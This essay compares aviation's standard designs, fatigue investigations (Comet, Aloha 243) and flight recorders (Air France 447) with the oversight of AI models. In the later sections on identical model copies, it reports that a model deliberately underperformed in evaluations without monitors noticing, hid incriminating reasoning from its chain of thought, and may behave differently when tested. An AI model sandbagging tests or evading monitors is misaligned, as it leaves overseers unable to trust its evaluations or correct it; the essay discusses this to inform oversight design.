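# What AI oversight can learn from standardization in aviation, nuclear power and other inspected engineering

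## What inspectors gain from standard designs, and what an AI model is

Standardization in engineering means building many units to one agreed design, from agreed parts, and keeping agreed records of their manufacture and service. Civil aviation relies on it heavily, while nuclear power has adopted it only in some countries. Regulators in both fields oversee machines too complicated for any inspector to judge from scratch. They manage this partly because what they learn about one machine applies to others like it. Researchers and governments now ask whether inspectors of AI could work the same way. The answer depends on how a standard design helps inspectors, and on whether a trained AI model has anything that corresponds to a design.

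### Approving a design and checking a unit

Under the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three separate kinds of approval. A design approval, usually a type certificate, covers the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. A production approval allows a company to build to that design under an approved quality system. An airworthiness approval covers a single aircraft and certifies that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

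Most of the work goes into approving the design. The applicant submits drawings, test reports and computations, and flies the aircraft for at least 150 hours to show that it functions reliably, or 300 hours if its turbine engines are of a type new to certificated aircraft. If the existing standards don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The approved type design must include the data inspectors need to determine "by comparison" the airworthiness of later products of the same type. An inspector looking at the four-hundredth aircraft can then check whether its wing matches the drawing, which takes far less work than establishing that a wing of this shape can carry the load.

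Before presenting a test aircraft to the FAA, the applicant must also show that its materials, parts and manufacturing processes match the type design, and must then leave the aircraft unchanged until the test. Otherwise the result would apply only to that prototype. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Alp also distinguishes testing that a design complies with the regulations from testing that the as-built product conforms to the design.

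The same distinction applies to faults. In 2026 the FAA proposed an order for certain Airbus A350s because some fasteners had not been given a double coat of sealant during production. A fault like this affects only the aircraft that went through the faulty step, whereas a flaw in the drawings affects every aircraft built from them.

### From one fault to a fleet

A manufacturer must report certain serious failures, such as an engine failure or a flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control, within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. The FAA can respond with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* allows a directive when an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. Each flight in breach of a directive is a separate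 violation. Owners who have modified the affected area of their aircraft are still bound by the directive, and must ask for approval if the modification prevents them from complying as written.

A recent case shows how quickly this can happen. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 pitched its nose down without a command. It lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer, the elevator aileron computer, as a possible contributing factor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that a software update had made the computer susceptible to such a malfunction. On 28 November EASA ordered operators to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, and the FAA issued an emergency order the same day. Airbus (2025) estimated that around 6,000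 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change.

According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the order covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but only about 550 were in a configuration that might need the work, which took three hours' labour per aircraft. Mechanics would have had to visit nearly four times as many aircraft if they had gone by model name alone, without records of which computer and software each one carried. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, refined the definition of an affected computer again.

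Regulators sometimes apply a finding about one aircraft type to similar types. After an Airbus EC 225 helicopter lost its horizontal stabilizer in flight, an FAA order also covered the AS 332, which might be affected "due to design similarity". In August 2026 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) required inspections for cracks near a forward door on 471 US-registered Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. AviationPros' *FAA Orders Fuselage Crack Inspections on Boeing 737 Max Jets* reported that Boeing had warned operators of the previous 737 generation in 2019, and extended the inspections to the MAX five years later because the two families have comparable engineering and production methods. In each case engineers had to judge which shared features mattered for the fault, and they could consult drawings to do so.

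### Four things to standardize

Aviation standardizes parts, operating records and the process of proving compliance, as well as designs. A nut or bolt made to an established industry specification can go into many different aircraft, so a bad batch can affect many aircraft. Defect reports must identify the product, the system involved and the nature of the failure, and flight recorders store data in forms that investigators know how to read. Every applicant for a type certificate must show compliance with all applicable requirements, tell the FAA how it did so, and sign a statement that it has complied.

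A regulator can require the same records and paperwork for fifty aircraft of different designs, which makes the aircraft easier to compare and their accidents easier to investigate. But it can't infer from a crack in one aircraft that another is cracked too, unless the two share a design or at least the part that cracked.

### The arithmetic of a shared design

Suppose an aircraft design has a hidden fault that occurs once per million flight hours. A fleet of 500 identical aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs 1.5 million hours a year, so the fault occurs about 1.5 times a year. If the same 500 aircraft were split into 50 designs of ten, each with a different but equally rare fault, each design would log 30,000 hours a year and its fault would occur about once in 33 years.

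The industry starts with the same accident rate in both cases, since 50 designs at 0.03 events a year each also total 1.5. But a repair achieves more in the uniform fleet. If investigators find the cause after the first event and engineers fix it at once everywhere the design is used, the uniform fleet has about one accident from this cause and then no more. In the divided fleet, investigators and engineers have to repeat this work for each of the 50 designs.

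| | One design, 500 aircraft | Fifty designs, ten aircraft each |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a design's first event | 8 months | 33 years |
| Chance that a given design's fault shows within 25 years | Nearly 100% | 53% |
| Expected events in 25 years, with a cure after each first event | 1 | 26 |
| Aircraft that share each fault | 500 | 10 |

Inspectors also learn more from a year without an event when the fleet is large. After one such year, they can be 95% confident that the uniform fleet's fault rate is below about 2 per million hours, but for a design with ten aircraft they can only rule out rates above about 100 per million hours.

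American rules for twin-engined aircraft that fly far from a diversion airport depend on this kind of pooling. For aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from such an airport, the Code of Federal Regulations sets a ceiling of 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged across the world fleet over twelve months. At that ceiling, 500 twinjets on the schedule above would have 60 shutdowns a year, enough to reveal a trend. A fleet of ten would have about one, so a single additional shutdown could double the measured rate.

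The drawback is that a design fault is present in all 500 aircraft. Until mechanics have repaired them, either the whole fleet flies with the fault or the whole fleet is grounded, whereas the divided industry would ground only ten. The calculation also assumes that the fault strikes at random, one aircraft at a time. A fault with a common trigger, such as a calendar date in a piece of software, could strike the whole fleet on the same day, including any backup aircraft of the same design. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Sharing a design therefore helps most with faults that appear rarely and in one aircraft at a time, provided somebody investigates the first one properly.

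### What a neural network is

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very large formula, loosely inspired by nerve cells, that turns one list of numbers into another. Its architecture is the fixed layout of the computation: how many stages there are, how many units each contains, and which outputs feed which inputs. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. A single unit with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Let it compute

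output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and b = −1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and b = 0, the output is 1 only when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The architecture has not changed at all, and the unit now does a different job. Large models have billions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

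Training sets the model's weights. A language model works on text cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that actually followed, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training use sample conversations, ratings of the model's answers and tasks with checkable results to push the model towards the conduct its developer wants.

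Designers choose the architecture, the training data and what training rewards, but not the behaviour. The finished weights produce the behaviour, and designers have to run tests to find out what it is. Most current language models use some variant of one architecture, the transformer, but they are not a fleet in the aviation sense. Two models with the same architecture and different weights may differ as much as the two versions of the small unit above.

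Copies of one trained model are much closer to a fleet. They have identical weights, and an operator can confirm this by comparing the files bit by bit, which is a stricter conformity check than any aircraft factory can manage. But the operator has no equivalent of an aircraft's engineering drawings. The weights specify the model completely, yet the operator can't tell from the file what a given number is for or which behaviours depend on it, and interpretability researchers are still trying to work that out. Identical copies can also respond differently to the same request, because software usually picks each next token at random according to the model's probabilities.

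Deployment adds more variation. To turn a model into an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary software that supplies a task and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The same weights may be used in a shopping assistant and in a program that can alter a company's servers, where a fault that is trivial in the shopping assistant could be serious.

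Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called the chain of thought, is part of the computation, because each new token depends on the text so far and intermediate results can pass through it. Stored in a transcript with the tool calls and their results, it gives an investigator a running account in plain language, which engineers rarely get from a failed machine. But this account comes from the system under investigation, whereas a flight recorder gets its data from separate sensors. Each token also follows a long calculation that the text doesn't record, and nothing guarantees that the written reasons are the ones that decided the outcome.

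### Earlier comparisons and their reservations

More has been written about the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, sorted into four groups. Three of the groups cover the early history of the technology, strategy between states, and international institutions. The fourth covers domestic safety regulation and draws on aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as well as nuclear power. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic. Its proposals include requiring developers to show that risks stay below preset thresholds, giving one external body a clear mandate, and collecting reports of accidents and near misses.

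The reservations across the 43 works are that software is intangible and hard to monitor, AI changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz replies that even a loose analogy can be useful, because it also supplies concepts and warnings. That seems right for strategy and diplomacy, but a loose analogy helps an inspector less, because a fleet-wide order is justified only if the units are alike.

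*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, is an early and direct case study of how aviation is adopting AI safety standards. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), it describes a measured approach that starts with non-critical uses. Hunt cautions, in a passage quoted by the healthcare company Censinet, that the "data-intensivity, opacity, and unpredictability" of many modern AI systems pose serious challenges for traditional certification. An opaque system gives inspectors no equivalent of a design drawing to check.

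Later authors mostly borrow aviation's institutions rather than its standard designs, and nothing they borrow requires AI models to resemble each other. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) praises the industry's layers of testing and mandatory reporting, and treats the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting manufacturers certify themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most informative on incident reporting, and endorses separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on aviation software and nuclear energy, among other fields, for a scheme of safety documentation and liability.

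Measurement is a harder problem in AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that capabilities change fast, so what an audit before release has to assess keeps changing, and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. It may also be too early for certification. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government unit CDEI, reported on interviews with experts from aerospace, nuclear safety and other fields. It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after the standards it certifies against.

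*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws the sharpest boundary, arguing that aviation's structural requirements can transfer to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, because these are fixed once written, but not to the systems themselves. Even if that is too pessimistic about the systems, a developer can write a complete and well-organized specification, train a model on it, and still have to test how far the model follows it.

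## The Comet: one tested airframe that explained a fleet

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. Three broke up in the air within a year. Engineers explained one loss, and probably a second, largely by testing another Comet on the ground until it failed.

British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began flying passengers in Comets on 2 May 1952. The aircraft cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the thin air outside. The difference reached 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual. Each flight put the cabin through one pressure cycle, in which the load rose to that level and fell back to zero. Metal that easily bears a load once may crack after thousands of cycles, which engineers call fatigue.

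### Two accidents and a premature return

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, near 27,000 feet, its last radio message broke off mid-sentence and the aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The official *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955) describes how BOAC suspended its Comet services and set up a committee with the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on airworthiness. With little wreckage to examine, the committee listed every cause its members could imagine, from vibrating control surfaces to fatigue in the wing, and thought fire the most likely. Nobody seriously suspected fatigue in the cabin, because de Havilland had pressurized a test section 18,000 times before it cracked.

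Engineers modified the fleet to address every suspected cause on the list, and Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later G-ALYY, flying from Rome to Cairo, broke up near Naples towards the end of its climb, killing all 21 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once, and the government withdrew the certificate of airworthiness from every Comet.

After the Elba accident, the airline couldn't use its fleet's uniformity to learn from the crash, because nobody knew which shared feature was at fault. The court blamed no one for returning the Comets to service. It heard that airlines in Britain and elsewhere did not ground a whole type over one unexplained accident.

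### The water tank

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, under its director, Sir Arnold Hall. On 18 April Hall decided to test a complete cabin under repeated pressure. The specimen was G-ALYU, a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurized flights.

Engineers put the cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water barely compresses, so the cabin would split without flying apart. With air, a burst would have equalled the explosion of a 500-pound bomb and would probably have destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. The engineers also flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and about every 1,000 simulated flights they raised the pressure a third above normal, as in a routine proving test.

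The cabin failed during one of those proving tests, after another 1,830 simulated flights. That brought the total to about 3,060 cycles (the report's photo captions give 3,057), less than a third of the 10,000 flights de Havilland had expected. The split started at the corner of an escape-hatch window. Algae from the water had discoloured part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin failed.

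Engineers at Farnborough then fixed strain gauges near the corners of similar windows. They estimated from the readings that the stress at the edge of the skin in normal flight was 43,000 pounds per square inch, about two thirds of the stress that would break the alloy outright. De Havilland had calculated an average of 28,000 over two or three inches of metal and had relied on tests to cover what the average missed.

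### Matching the wreckage

The tank test showed that a Comet cabin could fail early, but the investigators needed the wreckage to show that G-ALYP's cabin had. The Royal Navy used underwater television to find the wreckage and eventually raised about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight.

Engineers at Farnborough also built wooden models that came apart where they suspected the real cabin had, and released them from a balloon. The pieces fell in a way that matched the damage to the wreckage. The investigators reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, so they had boats trawl farther back along the flight path. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. A bolt hole near the corner of one window showed signs of fatigue, and the fractures ran outwards from there. Paint and scratches on the wings came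 from pieces of the cabin, so the wings had still been attached when the cabin burst.

The tank specimen had split at an escape hatch on its side, and G-ALYP had split on its roof. Both failed at the corner of an opening, where the design concentrated stress. The court accepted fatigue as the cause of the Elba crash. For the Naples crash, where the sea was too deep for salvage, it said only that the same explanation appeared to apply.

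### What one test can and cannot settle

Despite the match, both aircraft had failed well short of the 3,000 flights that Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, treated as a fair average life. G-ALYP had made 1,290 pressurized flights and G-ALYY only 900, and Tye doubted that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000.

Farnborough answered that aircraft built to the same drawings vary a great deal. Metal sheets differ slightly in thickness, and each rivet hole adds a small concentration of stress. Experience suggested that under high stress the strongest specimen of a design would last at least nine times as long as the weakest. Among the three Comets, the longest life was a little over three times the shortest. Tye conceded that he could name no other cause. He also conceded that eliminating the alternatives could make a possible cause the most probable one,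 and the court adopted that reasoning.

G-ALYU failed after 3,060 flights. If the nine-to-one ratio is right, the weakest Comet could have failed after as few as 340 flights and the strongest could have lasted about 27,500, depending on where G-ALYU fell in the range. One test can't settle that, but the weakest aircraft in the fleet can't outlast the one tested, and 3,060 flights was already far too few. A single early failure can therefore condemn a type, provided the cause lies in the design. De Havilland's test section survived 18,000 cycles, but that couldn't clear the Comet, because if the section was a strong specimen, a weak one might have lasted only 2,000.

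De Havilland's specimen also differed from the Comets in service. Before the fatigue test, engineers had loaded it to twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. This permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed corners, which lowered the stress there in later cycles and lengthened the specimen's life. No Comet in service had received that treatment. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he knew overloading might prolong the specimen's life but thought the result still left an ample margin. The specimen was also only part of a cabin, with a stiff bulkhead close to the critical windows.

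*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later test that put another Comet, G-ALYR, through 11,319 pressure cycles without loads on the wings. Cracks appeared at sixteen corners, and the first failure came after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU's. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris concluded that a test without flying and landing loads overestimates how long an airframe will last.

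| Airframe | Pressure cycles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYY | 900 | Broke up near Naples |
| G-ALYP | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
| G-ALYU | about 3,060 | Failed in the tank, with loads on the wings |
| G-ALYR | 6,042 | First crack close to failure in the tank, under pressure alone |
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner, after earlier overloading |

### From one test to scheduled inspections

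During the inquiry the Air Registration Board announced that it would require at least two airframes of each new prototype, one to test static strength and one to test fatigue. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the British rules of 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". This ruled out results like de Havilland's, which came from a cabin that had already been through strength tests.

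Designers also changed their requirements for aircraft structures. The Comet had a "safe life", a number of flights after which the operator would replace or repair critical parts. Boeing and other manufacturers preferred "fail-safe" structures, with alternative paths for the load and features to stop a growing crack. Modern rules combine the two in "damage tolerance", which requires a cracked structure to remain safe until the next scheduled inspection.

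To set an inspection interval, engineers need to know how fast cracks grow. The first crack in G-ALYR was a fifth of an inch long when inspectors found it, and 794 cycles later it was about to spread rapidly. An inspector who wanted two chances to catch it would have needed to look about every 400 flights. Cracks in G-ALYU, which was tested under more realistic loads, grew about four times as fast, which would cut the interval to about 100 flights. Even that assumes the inspector can find a very short crack. Atkinson and colleagues had stripped the paint and knew where to look. They estimated that about 90 per cent of the available life was gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long.

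### Aloha Airlines 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737-200 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its upper fuselage tore away. A flight attendant was lost overboard and eight people were seriously injured, but the crew landed the plane. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that the aircraft had completed 89,680 flight cycles in 35,496 hours.

Aviation had rules on fatigue by then, and engineers had known for years that this joint was weak. On the first 291 737s, Boeing had glued overlapping skin panels together, intending the glue to carry the load. The gluing process was hard to control, so some joints, at random, were badly bonded. Where the glue failed, the rivets took the load, and small cracks grew from a row of rivet holes until they could suddenly link up. Moisture made the problem worse. Two 737s built to the same drawings could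 therefore differ greatly in condition, depending on how well the glue had set and where the aircraft had flown.

Aloha's aircraft had flown short hops in salty air. Boeing recommended a major structural inspection every 20,000 flight hours, and Aloha did one every 15,000. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Aloha's aircraft made about three flights per hour in the air, while Boeing had assumed one and a half (NTSB, 1989). Aloha was therefore allowing about 45,000 flights between inspections, where Boeing's plan implied 30,000. Cabin fatigue depends mainly on the number of flights, so hours were the wrong basis for Aloha's schedule.

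The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) notes that before the accident, Aloha had found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s. Boeing's 1987 bulletin covered all the lengthwise joints, but the FAA required inspections only of the pair that its statistics suggested was most likely to crack, partly because of the work involved. Its order did not cover the joint that failed. Aloha's inspectors had also missed cracks that their equipment should have detected on a joint that the order did cover.

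The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* lists the probable cause as the maintenance programme's failure to find the damage. The board also criticized the FAA's narrow order and the lack of a permanent remedy for the joint. The FAA then ordered airlines to replace 7,200 rivets in each of the 291 oldest 737s, the group that shared the joint, within three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Orders New Rivets in Boeing 737s*.

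The FAA could tell from the shared drawing which aircraft were at risk. To find out how close any one of them was to failure, an inspector had to check its flight count and repair record and examine the metal carefully.

### Identical copies of a model

A thin sheet or badly set glue can make one airframe weaker than another, but copies of an AI model have identical weights, so they have no such differences. Weights also don't wear out. A copy that has answered a million requests has the same weights as a new one, unless somebody has trained it further.

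An early failure is therefore even stronger evidence about a model than it was about the Comet. If a tester finds a prompt that makes one copy give dangerous instructions, the same prompt should work about as often on every other copy in the same set-up. Without the nine-to-one spread between specimens, the only variation left is the randomness in how the software picks each token.

Clean results remain weaker evidence. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less often than about once in 1,000 runs of that kind. At a rate just under that limit, a service handling ten million such requests a day would still have nearly 10,000 failures.

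The test must also resemble service. De Havilland's test section gave a misleading result even though metal behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. An AI model may behave differently when tested, which adds a further difficulty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result shows ability but gives little evidence of how often the model would do this unprompted.

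Identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour in use, either. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and the company applies different limits to users under 18. Two people can therefore ask the same weights the same question and get different answers. OpenAI also tested the model in realistic browsing and workplace settings for faults such as unauthorized transactions and data loss, which a copy without tools can't cause.

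An inspector of a deployed model therefore needs a record like Aloha's maintenance file, listing the operator's standing instructions, the model's tools and permissions, and when any of these changed. It also matters what the inspector counts. If most conversations are harmless and a few let the model delete files, the number of conversations may be as poor a guide to an agent's exposure as flying hours were at Aloha.

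Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, produces a model that is no longer identical to the original. The new version may keep the original's faults and lose its safeguards, so the tester has to check both.

### How long a finding stays useful

A finding about an airframe can stay useful for decades, although airliners change during their service lives, sometimes substantially, as the Boeing 737 MAX did. Boeing stopped building 737s with the glued joint in 1972, but aircraft with that joint were still flying in 1988, and the FAA was still issuing orders on 737 fuselage joints in 2003.

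OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Farnborough took about five months from the Naples accident to its report, and the airlines had three years to replace the rivets. An investigation of GPT-6 Astra at Farnborough's pace would have finished after GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale. The findings would still matter to anyone using the older model, but they would not establish how the newer one behaves.

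OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, illustrates how unevenly one model's safety record carries over to another. Astra was much better at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, which made it harder to monitor. An inspector who assumed that Sol's results applied to Astra would have underestimated both the strength of its safeguards and the difficulty of monitoring it.

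A test can still be useful after its earlier results no longer apply. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier rounds of testing against Astra to check that they no longer worked. Similarly, the 1956 rule on unused test cabins applied to aircraft that de Havilland had never built. A developer can add to its collection of attacks with every release, but has to run the collection again each time the weights change.

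## Flight recorders and accident investigators

The engineers at Farnborough had wreckage, a spare Comet and a water tank, but no record of what had happened on board the aircraft that crashed. Airliners now carry two recorders to provide that record. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, radio calls, warnings and background noise. People call the pair the black box, although the cases are bright orange.

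### From a loop of wire to 25 hours of sound

David Warren, a chemist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, had the idea for a cockpit voice recorder after a Comet airliner broke up on its way from India in 1953. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*, he had seen a miniature recorder called the Minifon at a trade fair, and he realized that one in a cockpit could preserve everything the crew said up to the moment of a crash. In a 1954 memo to senior colleagues, quoted by the National Museum of Australia, he wrote that a record of the last moments before a crash would be "of inestimable value".

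Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* describes his prototype, which held four hours of speech and eight hours of instrument readings on a continuous loop. Once the loop was full, the machine recorded over the oldest material. Cockpit voice recorders still work this way, and investigators have lost a good deal of evidence because it was recorded over.

Australian authorities showed little interest. eMelbourne's *Black Box Flight Recorder* credits the breakthrough to a 1958 demonstration for Sir Robert Hardingham of Britain's Air Registration Board, which had advised on the Comet. Development then moved overseas. In 1966, American aircraft began carrying cockpit voice recorders that held 30 minutes of sound.

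Early American data recorders scratched a few measurements, including altitude, airspeed and heading, onto metal foil. American rules now require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 parameters, including the pilots' control inputs, the positions of the control surfaces, engine thrust and the state of the autopilot. The rules also set each parameter's range, accuracy and recording interval.

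Under ED-112A, the industry standard for flight recorders, manufacturers must show that the recorder's memory survives a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and the pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres. A beacon on the recorder sends out sound pulses underwater to guide searchers.

The FAA later raised the minimum for voice recorders from 30 minutes to two hours. In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a 25-hour standard for heavy commercial aircraft built from 2021, and Europe has the same rule. The NTSB asked the FAA for a 25-hour rule in 2018, and Congress ordered one in 2024. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) covers airliners built since 16 May 2025 and sets deadlines in 2027 and 2029 for other new aircraft.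 Congress set a deadline of 16 May 2030 for existing airliners to have 25-hour recorders. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026, confirms that they must meet this deadline without any further rule.

The FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule partly because of cost. A 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft, but replacing a working recorder costs around $25,000. The FAA multiplied that by 23,273 aircraft and got $582 million. The NTSB counted 13,500 aircraft that would need a new recorder, and L3Harris, which makes recorders, counted 8,243. At the FAA's price per unit, those counts would put the total at about $338 million or $206 million.

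### Air France 447: two years without the recorders

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The crew sent no distress call, and no radar covered the area. The French accident investigation authority, the Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), had to begin with 24 messages that the aircraft had sent automatically to the airline's maintenance system between 2:10 and 2:15 Universal Time (BEA, 2009). They showed that the aircraft's airspeed measurements had stopped agreeing with each other.

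An airliner measures airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice can block them, so investigators suspected the probes early on.

The French and Brazilian navies also collected floating debris, which investigators sorted into about 1,000 parts and laid out in a hangar in the shape of the aircraft. BEA's *Interim Report n°2* (2009) describes what they inferred from it. Galleys and toilet doors throughout the cabin had buckled under vertical loads. Three oxygen-mask containers had crumpled while shut, so the cabin had not lost pressure in flight. The life jackets were still in their packaging, which suggests that nobody had prepared to land on water. According to Flying magazine's summary of the early findings, the aircraft had reached the sea in one piece, roughly level and with little forward speed.

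So BEA knew how the trouble had probably started and how the flight had ended, but not what had happened in the four minutes between. In December 2009 it said that the causes were still undetermined. Based on the evidence it had, its first recommendations were for longer-lasting underwater beacons and for research into high-altitude ice that could lead to better tests for Pitot probes.

The beacons on the two recorders were designed to transmit for at least 30 days. In spring 2010 searchers covered 6,300 square kilometres of ocean and found nothing. On 2 April 2011 they located the wreckage 3,900 metres down, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last position the aircraft had transmitted. They raised both recorders a month later.

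### What the recorders added

BEA's *Final Report* (2012) describes how technicians dried the memory boards in an oven for a day and a half or more, then compared their electrical properties with those of undamaged boards. The voice recorder needed four new components. Even then, the manufacturer's equipment started and stopped the audio in the wrong places, so BEA had to read the memory chips one by one and rebuild the files with its own software. Two days after starting the readout, BEA had all of the about 1,300 parameters and the full two hours of sound. The standard design helped here too, because BEA had working boards for comparison and a manufacturer who could explain the file format.

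The recordings showed what happened in the missing four minutes. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the airspeed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. That reading was wrong for only 29 seconds. The procedure for such a failure mostly required the crew to hold suitable pitch and thrust until they had worked out what was wrong. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed.

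At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot at the controls kept pulling it up. When the captain came back from his rest break, 51 seconds after the continuous warning began, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28. The engines had responded to the crew's commands throughout, and neither copilot had mentioned the stall warning.

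The data also showed that the stall warning could mislead pilots. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, and the warning stopped even though the stall was getting worse. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

BEA still thought that ice in the probes had probably set off the accident. But the false speed readings had lasted about a minute at most, and the aircraft had been flyable when they began, so investigators examined why two qualified pilots had lost control of it. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and nothing in the cockpit showed them the wing's angle to the air. BEA now recommended regular practice in recovering from high-altitude stalls, and asked regulators to consider a display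 of that angle. Better probes, the remedy that the early evidence supported, would have removed one trigger for such an emergency but left other crews just as unprepared for the rest.

BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) called the recorders' contribution "decisive". Air France (2011) said BEA's account replaced two years of assumptions.

### What the recorders left out

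The data recorder stored the speed shown on the left-hand display, as the rules required, but the copilot flying the aircraft was sitting on the right. BEA worked out part of what he had seen from the memories of other computers in the wreckage. It couldn't establish what the guidance bars on his display showed when they reappeared, or whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot.

BEA asked for recorders to cover both sides, and for a camera facing the instrument panel. It said investigators had been asking for cameras for ten years without real progress. The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2025), from an advisory group that included manufacturers, operators and unions, opposes requiring cameras in airliners. The committee worried that footage could leak, and that images are so persuasive that investigators could misread them without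 noticing.

Even a complete recording wouldn't have explained why the pilots ignored the stall warning. BEA had a group of pilots, a doctor and a cognitive scientist study their behaviour, and published its final report nearly fourteen months after it had the data. The report gave only possible reasons, such as that pilots rarely hear the warning in training, or that the crew may have thought they were flying too fast. The NTSB cautions against drawing conclusions from its cockpit transcripts alone (Brazy, 2000, *Cockpit Voice Recorder Group Chairman's Factual Report*).

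### Prevention without blame

BEA investigated under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that created ICAO. The annex makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes assigning blame or liability. The country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation. Air France 447 crashed in international waters, so France led because the aircraft was registered there. Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal appointed representatives to the investigation, and ten other countries that had lost citizens named observers. The country that builds an aircraft or its engines takes part because other aircraft may have the same fault.

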